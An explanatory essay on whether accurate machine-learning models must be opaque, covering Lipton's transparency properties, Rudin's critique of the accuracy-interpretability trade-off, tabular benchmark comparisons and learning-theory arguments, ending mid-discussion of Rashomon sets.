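# Must accurate machine-learning models be opaque? Deep networks analysed as a feature extractor and a decision layer

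## What does it mean to call a learned system opaque?

In machine learning, a model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even when they can see every number inside it. Deep neural networks, the models behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, are the standard example. Banks, hospitals and courts use learned models to score loan applicants, patients and defendants, and opacity makes those scores hard to check for mistakes or to contest. Many researchers accept these problems because they assume that a model which predicts well must be hard to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "opaque" can refer to several different problems, and partly because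 defenders of the assumption make different claims.

### From parameters to a decision

A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Take a lender that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay. The quantities the model receives about each applicant are its input variables: income, debt and the number of late payments, say. A linear model multiplies each of them by a weight and adds up the results:

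$$\text{score} = b + w_1 \cdot \text{income} + w_2 \cdot \text{debt} + w_3 \cdot \text{late payments}$$

A training procedure sets the parameters $b$, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. It compares the model's predictions with the known outcomes of past loans, computes a penalty for the errors (the loss), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on cases not used in training. If $w_3$ is −20, each late payment lowers an applicant's score by 20 points, and a loan officer who thinks that is too harsh can object.

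A deep network is also a function with parameters, but it has far more of them and arranges them in layers. Suppose the input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers and applies a simple nonlinear rule to it, for instance "replace anything negative with zero". The results go to the second layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on:

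$$h_1 = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \quad h_2 = \sigma(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \quad \dots$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, the $W$s and $b$s are parameters, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear rule. The numbers in $h_1$, $h_2$ and the later layers are learned features: training settled what they respond to, and no person chose them. The last layer turns the final set of learned features into one score per class, called a logit, and the network's decision is the class with the highest logit. (Whether that last step can be studied apart from all the others is a question for later.)

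Without the nonlinear rule, two layers would collapse into one, since $W_2(W_1 x)$ is just $(W_2 W_1)x$, and the whole stack would be a linear model. The rule makes the network what *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) describes as a piecewise-affine mapping. Within a small region of possible photographs, the network behaves like a linear model, but its weights change from region to region, and there are a great many regions.

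### Lipton's three properties

By 2016 researchers routinely described linear models as interpretable and deep networks as uninterpretable, usually without defining the term. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that the term had no agreed meaning. He divided transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three properties that a model can have or lack independently.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The three-variable loan model meets this standard. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though human patience limits how far people can disagree about it. Experimenters treat simulatability as a matter of degree, measuring how well a person can predict the model's output from the information they provide.

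*Decomposability* requires that each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) have an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Lipton notes that mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution. No comparable guarantee exists for deep networks on a new problem. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this gap "learning opacity" to distinguish it from the opacity of the predictions, and points out that designers with full access to the training process may still not understand how the network learns.

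Suppose the lender improves its linear model by replacing the three input variables with 5,000 engineered ones. The model is no longer simulatable, because a person taking five seconds per multiplication would need about seven hours to score one applicant. It is no longer decomposable either. One of the new variables might be the logarithm of debt over income, counted only for applicants whose oldest account is under 18 months old, and a loan officer could not judge whether a weight of 0.03 on that quantity is reasonable. Even weights on simple variables are fragile. Lipton gives the example of flu, where the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The model is still algorithmically transparent, because the lender's statisticians know what the training procedure does and which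 solution it will converge to.

If the photograph classifier has 25 million parameters, the same person would need about four years without sleep to work through its calculations, even if each parameter entered only one multiplication. The classifier also lacks algorithmic transparency, and it is only partly decomposable. Its inputs are easy to explain, since a pixel value is the brightness of a colour at a point. Lipton uses this to argue that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep ones, because a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match the performance of a network that works from raw ones. The argument is fair for inputs, but Lipton's definition of decomposability also covers parameters and intermediate calculations. The network does much worse on those, because its learned features come with no description. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this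 "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts his worry that such representations may correspond to no familiar concept in language.

Knowing a model's family is not enough to tell whether it is opaque. Lipton states that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

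### A network whose every number is visible

Duede (2022) writes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that deep networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, because people can inspect every weight on every connection and a computer can carry out the whole calculation. The networks are still opaque because people cannot, in general, restate the trained formula in terms of the thing it is about, so that they see how its parts interact and contribute to the output. The owner of the photograph classifier can rerun every step and get the same answer each time, and still not know why the network labelled a picture "husky" rather than "wolf".

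Drawing on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, Duede says that we don't know which high-level rule a deep network follows or how its weights implement that rule. In ordinary software, a programmer starts with a rule and writes code that carries it out. A deep network's weights come from training, and if they carry out a rule that a person could state, nobody has stated it. (Creel calls knowledge of the rule "algorithmic transparency", but Lipton uses the same phrase for knowledge of the training procedure.) *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adds that this kind of opacity affects the experts who build a system as much as the people who use it.

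Rudin uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that a company keeps secret, but these are separate problems. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, yet Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be quite readable if the company published it. Publishing the photograph classifier would not make it any easier to understand. People who say that accuracy requires opacity mean the kind that comes from complexity.

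### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

One response to an opaque model is to build an interpretable one instead, constrained from the start so that people can read its actual computation. Rudin gives an example for the same task as COMPAS, a model that consists entirely of a few rules an algorithm found in data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

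The other response keeps the opaque model and adds a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. One kind is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output. Another is a simple model that imitates the opaque one.

Rudin's objection to the second response is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. Even when its predictions agree with the model's, it can misdescribe how the model reaches them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both correlate with race in the data, an imitation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, which would mislead a judge who relied on it to understand the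 original.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that Rudin's worry is too sweeping, because it fits methods that only observe inputs and outputs, while some methods look inside the network. They cite a test of saliency maps by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, which some methods passed and others failed. Their reply shows that post hoc explanations differ in quality, but not that the good ones are complete. Crook and colleagues concede that saliency maps can leave out less important influences, which may be the ones an investigation of bias needs.

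The two responses differ in whether they can reduce accuracy. A post hoc explanation leaves the original model unchanged, so, as Lipton observes, it does not reduce predictive performance. Any loss of accuracy would come only from using an interpretable model instead. Pointing to explanation software therefore does not address whether a model must lose accuracy to be interpretable.

### The DARPA chart

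The belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is older than deep learning's success. The statistician Leo Breiman described a conflict between accuracy and simplicity in 2001, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, replied that he had not encountered this conflict in his own work. The trade-off is best known from a chart.

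In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. According to the call, often the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. The next day the programme manager showed prospective bidders a chart of the same idea, in slides also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). The chart plots fifteen labels, from neural nets to Markov models, with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis, but neither axis has numbers.

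Rudin reprinted the chart as "a fictional depiction", and in later slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, she called it "phony baloney". She objects that no data generated the chart, its axes have no units, and it names no dataset. It is also unclear which algorithms a fair version would compare, such as whether it would set a decision-tree method from 1984 against a deep network from 2018. She also rejects the experiment that the chart seems to imply, running several algorithms once on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at results, find errors in the data, fix them and train again. A readable model makes that easier, so interpretability might raise accuracy over a whole project, as she says it did in her work on electrical grid failures in New York.

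DARPA never claimed that the chart was based on measurements. The 2016 slides label it "notional". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reprints it with that label and softens the text to "there seems to be" a tension. Turek's later presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still shows the chart, dated "circa 2016". The idea has spread despite the caveat. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), a paper on medical images, includes a figure headed "Accuracy vs Interpretability" in its introduction to the subject. Rudin is right that the chart is not evidence for a trade-off, but showing that no trade-off exists would require measurements.

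It is also odd to read the chart as a law, because it appears on a slide about a "new approach" to making models more explainable while keeping performance high. If accuracy strictly required opacity, DARPA would have been funding research with an impossible goal.

### Three claims under one name

What DARPA believed was evidently weaker than "must". At least three claims go by the name of the accuracy-interpretability trade-off.

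The claim that opacity is necessary for top performance means that no interpretable model could match the best opaque one, however long people looked for it. Crook and colleagues state a careful version, restricted to "some real-world tasks". Establishing the claim takes a mathematical argument or an exhaustive search, because it covers models that nobody has built yet. One accurate interpretable model refutes it for that model's task but leaves other tasks open. A failed attempt to build such a model proves little, since the next team may do better. Crook and colleagues reasonably give weight to decades of failure with simpler methods in image recognition and language, but this evidence is inductive and falls short of proof. Rudin's evidence against the claim is also inductive. She reports that she has never met a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but her applications come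 from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the input variables are often meaningful in themselves.

The claim that opacity usually accompanies top performance is about frequency, so testing it requires a broad sample of tasks, equal effort on both opaque and interpretable models, and an agreed way to measure interpretability. Single cases can't settle it because they point both ways. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites particle physicists who expect a trade-off "generically" whenever neural networks are involved, but also cites a study by Dold and Fahrion that it counts as a case where no trade-off needed to arise. *Improving Explanations* (2026) finds the wider literature divided and reports that the sceptics attribute much of the confusion to the lack of an objective measure of interpretability.

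**Opaque models take less work to build.** Rudin largely accepts this claim. Constraints such as "use few rules" make the optimisation harder, experts have to decide what would count as readable in their field, and many organisations employ nobody with the training. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* therefore describes a trade-off between interpretability and specialist labour, rather than between interpretability and accuracy. Crook and colleagues add time as a third dimension. A team on a fixed schedule may have to choose between performance and explainability, while more time can improve both. They also insist, fairly, that any comparison should give the team explaining a black box as many hours as the team building an interpretable model. Testing these claims requires a record of the hours, money and computing that went into each model, as well as its accuracy.

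If opaque models are merely cheaper, a hospital can decide that a readable one is worth the extra money, but if accuracy requires opacity, no amount of money will buy a readable model that is as accurate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that the supposed trade-off can be used to justify opaque models even though the loss from avoiding them may often be small. A vendor that built an opaque model because it was cheaper has an obvious reason to tell the hospital that opacity was necessary.

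## Do interpretable models lose accuracy on tabular data?

Tabular data has one row per case and one column per input variable, like a spreadsheet. Loan applications, patient records and criminal histories usually come in this form. It is well suited to measuring the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because researchers have built their strongest interpretable models for it and can compare them with opaque ones on the same data. The two are very close in accuracy on many datasets, but on others the opaque models are more accurate by a margin that might matter to a bank or hospital. The best opaque models have also improved recently.

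### How an additive model computes a prediction

In the linear loan model, every late payment costs the same number of points. That is a strong assumption, since going from no late payments to one may matter more than going from six to seven. A generalized additive model (GAM) drops it by replacing each weight with a curve, known as a shape function, which the training procedure fits to the data:

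$$\text{score} = b + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + f_3(\text{late payments})$$

Suppose $b$ is 1.5, and an applicant's income contributes −0.2, their debt −0.4 and their two late payments −1.1. The score is then −0.2. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the score into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, which gives a 45% chance of repayment. A loan officer can see that the late payments lowered the score more than income and debt combined. If the curve for late payments has a value of −0.6 at one late payment, the officer can also calculate that the applicant would have had a 57% chance with one instead of two.

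The sum cannot capture interactions, in which the effect of one input variable depends on another. This makes the model easy to read but is also its main weakness. If heavy debt is dangerous for low earners and harmless for high earners, a single debt curve has to average over both groups. A GAM can include some interactions by adding terms for pairs of variables, such as $f_{12}(\text{income}, \text{debt})$, which a person can still inspect as a heat map. If that term adds 0.4 for the applicant above, the score becomes 0.2 and the chance of repayment 55%.

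An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves out of small decision trees. Training starts with flat curves and updates them one variable at a time. For income, it fits a small tree that uses only income to predict some of the model's remaining error, then adds a fraction of that tree's output to the income curve. It does the same for debt and late payments, and repeats the cycle for many rounds. A sum of trees that use only income is still a function of income alone, so the finished model is additive. A separate step looks for pairs of variables whose interactions are worth adding. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard search as a greedy heuristic that considers only pairs, so it can miss interactions among three or more variables.

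The pairs matter much more on some datasets than on others. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, ran EBMs with and without them on six datasets, along with a linear model. For the first three datasets in the table below, the models predict a number, so the measure is prediction error and lower is better. For the other three, they predict a yes or no, and the measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

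| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | error | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 |
| Bike rentals | error | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| White wine quality | error | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival | AUC | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| Income (Adult) | AUC | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 |

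Modelling pairs of features halves the error on the bike-rental data but barely helps on the income data. Koike attributes the bike result to strong interactions. For instance, eight in the morning is probably busy on a working day and quiet on a Sunday, and a single curve for the hour can't express that difference. Pairs also have limits. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that GAMs lose performance on datasets dominated by high-order interactions, though they stay competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially when the dataset is small.

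### Rudin's credit and recidivism cases

Rudin draws on her own applied work to argue that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and two cases from that work come up often in the debate.

The credit case comes from a public challenge that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018. Entrants received about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with 23 input variables each, and had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. A team that included Rudin built what *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) calls a two-layer additive risk model. The team sorted the input variables into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. A small additive model for each group produces a probability of default, and a second layer weights and combines the ten probabilities. The team also forced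 the predicted risk to move in the expected direction for many variables, so that a longer credit history, for example, could not raise an applicant's predicted risk.

The study compared the additive risk model with logistic regression (the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes), decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks of two, four and eight layers. Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees, which makes them accurate but hard to read. Each model was trained on nine tenths of the data and predicted the remaining tenth, and this was done ten times. The additive risk model had the best average on all three accuracy measures by a small margin. Its lead over the random forests, the boosted trees and some of the neural networks was statistically significant.

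The team cut each input variable into intervals before training. Every classifier did better on the intervals than on the raw numbers, and with the intervals they all performed about equally well. An earlier account of the same entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), had predicted similar performance because the 23 input variables were already meaningful. A bank that compared logistic regression on raw numbers with a black box on well-prepared data could therefore mistake a difference in preprocessing for a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

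That may explain some of the disagreement within credit scoring. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that tree ensembles are more popular than models such as logistic regression because they predict better, and that this gives lenders a trade-off between interpretability and performance. The FICO result doesn't refute that for lending in general, because its applicants came from a pre-screened group in which about half would default. The team describes this group as particularly challenging to predict. A complex model might find more predictive patterns in an ordinary loan book.

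The recidivism case is the three-rule list for predicting rearrest. COMPAS, its commercial rival, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. The algorithm behind the list, CORELS, looks for the rule list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

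With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Most rule-learning methods add rules one at a time without guaranteeing that the final list is the best, but CORELS proves that no other list does better on this formula. On the Broward County data, it finished in under a minute.

The match with COMPAS is weaker evidence about the trade-off than it looks. COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and Rudin says that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Matching it shows that courts may be paying for factors they don't need, but not that three rules can match a boosted forest. For that, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting recidivism under many definitions of it.

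COMPAS illustrates a drawback of long questionnaires that accuracy tables don't show. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. A long questionnaire may therefore be less accurate in a busy courthouse than in a validation study.

Rudin and her co-authors later generalised from cases like these in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which asserts that most algorithms reach similar accuracy on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts older support for this idea, a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of benchmark datasets. The remaining predictive power may still matter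 to a lender with a million loans.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Cases from one research group can't show how often an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, because a group that specialises in interpretable models will put more effort into them and may pick problems that suit them.

A group of German researchers has run two broader comparisons. In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five additive models with six common alternatives on twelve datasets. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) expanded the comparison to seven additive models, seven commonly used machine-learning models and twenty tabular benchmark datasets. They searched extensively over every model's settings, for a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance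 and interpretability for tabular data.

The word "strict" limits the conclusion, which denies only that a more readable model must be less accurate. A black box could still be slightly more accurate on some of the twenty datasets, and a company choosing a model for one particular dataset would want to know by how much. Still, the tuning makes this study better evidence than Rudin's cases about tabular problems in general, and the study compares additive models directly with the usual alternatives.

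Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a much larger study, but it compared interpretable methods only with each other. They used more than 700,000 training runs to evaluate sixteen methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome (regression) and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome (classification). The methods they class as interpretable include linear models, decision trees, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The study did not test random forests, boosted forests or ordinary neural networks, so it cannot show how much accuracy people give up by avoiding them.

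The "interpretability tax" that Billa and colleagues describe is extra training time. Methods that explicitly search for a small model, such as an optimal sparse decision tree, take significantly longer to train than the standard baselines. Billa and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy interpretable models lose compared with black boxes, and they do not claim to have done so. The longer training times support the idea that opaque models take less work to build, but only for the work a computer does.

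The study does show how much the choice of interpretable model matters. On the regression datasets, the ranking of methods was fairly stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top, and measurable properties of a dataset helped to predict which method would do well. On the classification datasets, there was no stable ranking, and the same properties helped little. (The total of sixteen methods counts EBMs, decision trees and two others twice, because they appear in both groups.) A single decision tree doing worse than a neural network is therefore weak evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy.

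### Where the black boxes win

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) studies post hoc explanations, but it also reports how well several kinds of model predicted the outcomes, as reference points. The four black boxes (a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine) had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves (splines) and 0.883 for a linear model.

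The additive model puts a positive and a negative case in the wrong order 10.0% of the time, about a fifth more often than the black boxes, which do so 8.3% of the time. These rates come from AUC, which applies only to the eight classification datasets among the thirteen the researchers used. The 95% intervals around the two averages don't overlap, but they reflect only how the researchers happened to split each dataset into training and test rows. Results vary substantially more between datasets. The gap is real for these eight datasets, but its size could easily differ on another eight.

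Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions, which their additive model leaves out. An EBM with pairwise interactions might close some of it, so 0.017 is probably too high an estimate of the performance lost to interpretability. But 0.917 is the average of four black boxes, and a team would deploy the best one, which must score at least that high. Selbæk and Hammer also chose datasets with many continuous variables and excluded a credit dataset of mostly yes-or-no columns. The third decimal place is therefore meaningless as a general figure, though none of this makes the comparison unfair.

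The same experiment is also relevant to keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigned to the input variables. The best of these predictors, built from a popular method called SHAP, had an AUC of 0.895, slightly below the 0.900 of the additive model they had trained directly. So a person who reads only the explanation curves learns about as much as they would from an additive model. The curves omit the part of the black box that makes it more accurate.

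Another contrary result comes from a study of bicycle traffic. In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) predicted daily counts of cyclists in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. They trained several versions of each type of model, from small to large, and ranked them all by interpretability, first by type on an existing scale and then by number of parameters. They found a significant negative correlation between interpretability and predictive performance among the interpretable models, but not among the black boxes.

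This is evidence of a trade-off among interpretable models, where accepting a less readable model can improve predictions, at least for bicycle counts. Moving from a black box to an even more opaque one brings no reliable gain. The correlation doesn't measure how far the best interpretable model was behind the best black box, which a city planner would need to know. Koike's bike-rental results also show a trade-off among interpretable models, since the EBM with pairs is harder to read and far more accurate than the one without.

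### Tabular foundation models

For years, boosted trees such as XGBoost were the benchmark for accuracy on tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that they generally outperform deep networks on such data, so an interpretable model that matched XGBoost could reasonably be considered as accurate as the best models available. Tabular foundation models have weakened that inference. TabPFN, the best known, is a large neural network that its developers trained on synthetic tables. Given a new dataset, it takes the rows with known outcomes as part of its input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Its size and structure make it thoroughly opaque.

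Jia and colleagues compared it with both older black boxes and interpretable models on small regression datasets. They ranked six models by average error on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a model with the lowest error on every dataset would have an average rank of 1.

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four added interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
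| PyGAM (spline-based) with the same interactions | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

The EBM ranked above XGBoost, as Rudin would have predicted, but below TabPFN. Ranks don't show how much accuracy differed, and a model that always comes second may be only slightly less accurate than the first. The datasets also had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten input variables, and additive models tend to do well on data of that size anyway. PyGAM did worse than plain linear regression despite being a more flexible additive model, so being additive doesn't guarantee that a model will be accurate.

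The EBM in this table used interactions chosen with the help of TabPFN. Jia and colleagues trained TabPFN first, used a post hoc method to find which groups of variables interacted in its predictions, and gave the four most frequent groups to the EBM. These groups could contain up to three variables, whereas the standard search does not cover groups of three. Across their experiments, EBMs with interactions chosen this way generally predicted better than EBMs with the standard ones. The final model does not use TabPFN, and people can inspect its terms. Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to discover patterns and set a baseline, so long as they are not the final product.

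The evidence on larger tables is thinner. In 2026 AIMultiple, an industry analyst firm whose benchmark deserves more caution than a peer-reviewed one, tested foundation models against boosted trees and logistic regression. On tables of 1,001 to 10,000 rows with mixed variable types, the foundation model LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 85.5%, against 83.4% for the best older model. On mixed tables with more than 10,000 rows, the lead was 89.2% to 87.6%. If those leads hold up, an EBM that matches boosted trees is now a point or two behind the best available model on such data, a small gap that did not exist when earlier studies found a tie.

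### Do people understand the models called interpretable?

These comparisons all measure accuracy carefully, but interpretability is mostly assumed. Obster and colleagues rank models by type and parameter count. Billa and colleagues use structural proxies for readability, such as tree size, because they see no objective way to compare it across different kinds of model. Kruschel and colleagues examined the plots their models produced, but only qualitatively. If people can't follow an additive model, its tie with a black box is much weaker evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones.

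Koike argues that practitioners often cannot check a typical explainable boosting machine (EBM) against what is known about the subject, because its curves and heat maps have irregular contours and sharp local jumps. His own model includes at most fifteen pairs of variables and allows each pair only one smooth hill or dip. It is competitive with additive models that have no pairs, but its error is higher than that of the EBM with pairs, at 0.589 versus 0.462 on California house prices and 66.0 versus 49.4 on bike rentals. On those datasets, anyone who shares Koike's standard of readability faces a trade-off between readability and accuracy, even though the literature calls both models interpretable.

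In a more direct test, researchers asked users in two real policy settings to predict a model's output, identify its most important input variable, and say how well they felt they understood it. People did about as well with black boxes as with interpretable models. The researchers suggest that interpretable models may be harder to understand than their reputation implies, and that extra information about a model may confuse people and make them worse at the tasks.

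Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that had either two or eight input variables, and whose weights were either shown or hidden. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's weights were also less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

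These results are evidence against the assumption that showing people a simple model is enough, but much weaker evidence against Rudin's preference for interpretable models. The "black box" in the apartment experiments was an ordinary linear model with its weights hidden, so it was opaque in the way COMPAS is, and participants could have understood it at a glance if the researchers had shown them the weights. The participants were also laypeople making quick estimates. An auditor with a week to study a lender's EBM could trace a suspicious refusal to a particular curve and ask the lender to justify it. Experiments on apartment prices can't measure how often that would work.

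## When does theory predict that interpretability costs accuracy?

Interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes on some tabular datasets and slightly less accurate on others. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on a sample will predict new cases, can explain both results. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on how much data is available, how random the outcomes are, and how closely simple models can approximate complex ones. These conditions favour interpretable models on many tabular datasets, but the same reasoning gives much less reason to expect them to match black boxes on photographs and text.

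### Approximation error and estimation error

Interpretability has no agreed definition, so Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, assume only that someone can judge whether each candidate model is interpretable. The interpretable models form a subset of the candidates, and enforcing interpretability means picking the model in that subset with the fewest errors on the training data. If the candidates are neural networks of various depths, the subset might be the networks with no hidden layer, which are linear models.

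The error rate of the chosen model on new cases has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}$$

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class, which a team could identify only if it knew the whole population. The estimation error is the extra error from having only a sample, because the model that performs best on a sample is rarely the best for the whole population.

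Restricting the class can't reduce the approximation error, since every interpretable model was already among the candidates. It can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer chances to fit the sample by luck. According to a standard result that Dziugaite and colleagues use, the estimation error has an upper limit that shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{capacity of the class}}{\text{number of training cases}}}$$

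Capacity here means the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. A class with high capacity can fit almost any small sample, including patterns that occur in it only by chance.

To see how approximation error and estimation error interact, suppose the full class has an approximation error of 0.10 and the interpretable class has one of 0.12. Suppose also that sixteen times as much data divides each class's estimation error by four.

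| | Full class | Interpretable class |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13 |
| Sixteen times the data | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.12 + 0.0025 = 0.1225 |

With the small sample, the interpretable model is more accurate, even though the full class contains a better model than any in the interpretable class. The two classes are equally accurate at 2.25 times the original data, and beyond that the full class is more accurate. As the amount of data grows without limit, the gap approaches 0.02, the difference between the approximation errors.

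The claim that top performance requires opacity is therefore about approximation error, but a benchmark measures the sum of approximation and estimation error. If an interpretable model and a black box perform equally well on 10,000 loan applications, the interpretable class may contain a model as good as any, or the sample may be too small for the black box to perform better. A bank with ten million applications can't infer from that result how the two would compare on its own data.

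The square-root rule is a worst-case limit, so real estimation errors can be much smaller and needn't fall at that rate. Dziugaite and colleagues also treat interpretability as a yes-or-no property that doesn't depend on the training data. Their analysis doesn't cover the common case in which a team trains a model, then looks at it to decide whether it is readable.

### The cost of finding a readable model

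A readable model can take a lot of computation to find even when it is no less accurate than an opaque one. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest have this form, with "male" and "aged 18 to 20" as the conditions in A. Computer scientists have proved that no fast algorithm can reliably learn rules in this form unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most of them believe to be different, are the same.

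The task becomes easy if the algorithm can write its answer in a different form. Any "A or B or C" rule is equivalent to a list of clauses, each of which joins one condition from A, one from B and one from C with "or". The rule predicts an arrest if every clause holds. One clause from Rudin's rules would be "male, or aged 21 to 23, or more than three prior offences". With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 64,000 possible clauses. An algorithm can start with all of them and delete each one that fails for some person in the data who did have a new arrest. If any "A or B or C" rule fits the training data perfectly, the remaining clauses will too. However, the list may contain thousands of clauses, which is too many to read easily.

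This gives a mathematical basis for the claim that opaque models take less work to build. But the proof concerns the worst case, and CORELS found Rudin's rules quickly on the real data.

### Many good models

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) observed that many different models often have about the same error. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after the Kurosawa film in which four people describe the same crime differently. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five input variables out of 30 for a linear model. Breiman found that many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the best one, and that the variables that appear to matter differ from model to model.

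For example, in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took several models with similar accuracy on credit data from the FICO challenge and scrambled one variable, the share of their credit limits that borrowers were using. This raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23% and that of the boosted trees by 3%, but did not change the loss of the two-layer additive model.

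Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned Breiman's observation into an argument that simple accurate models exist. They define the Rashomon set as every model whose training loss is within a margin $\theta$ of the best:

$$\{f : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

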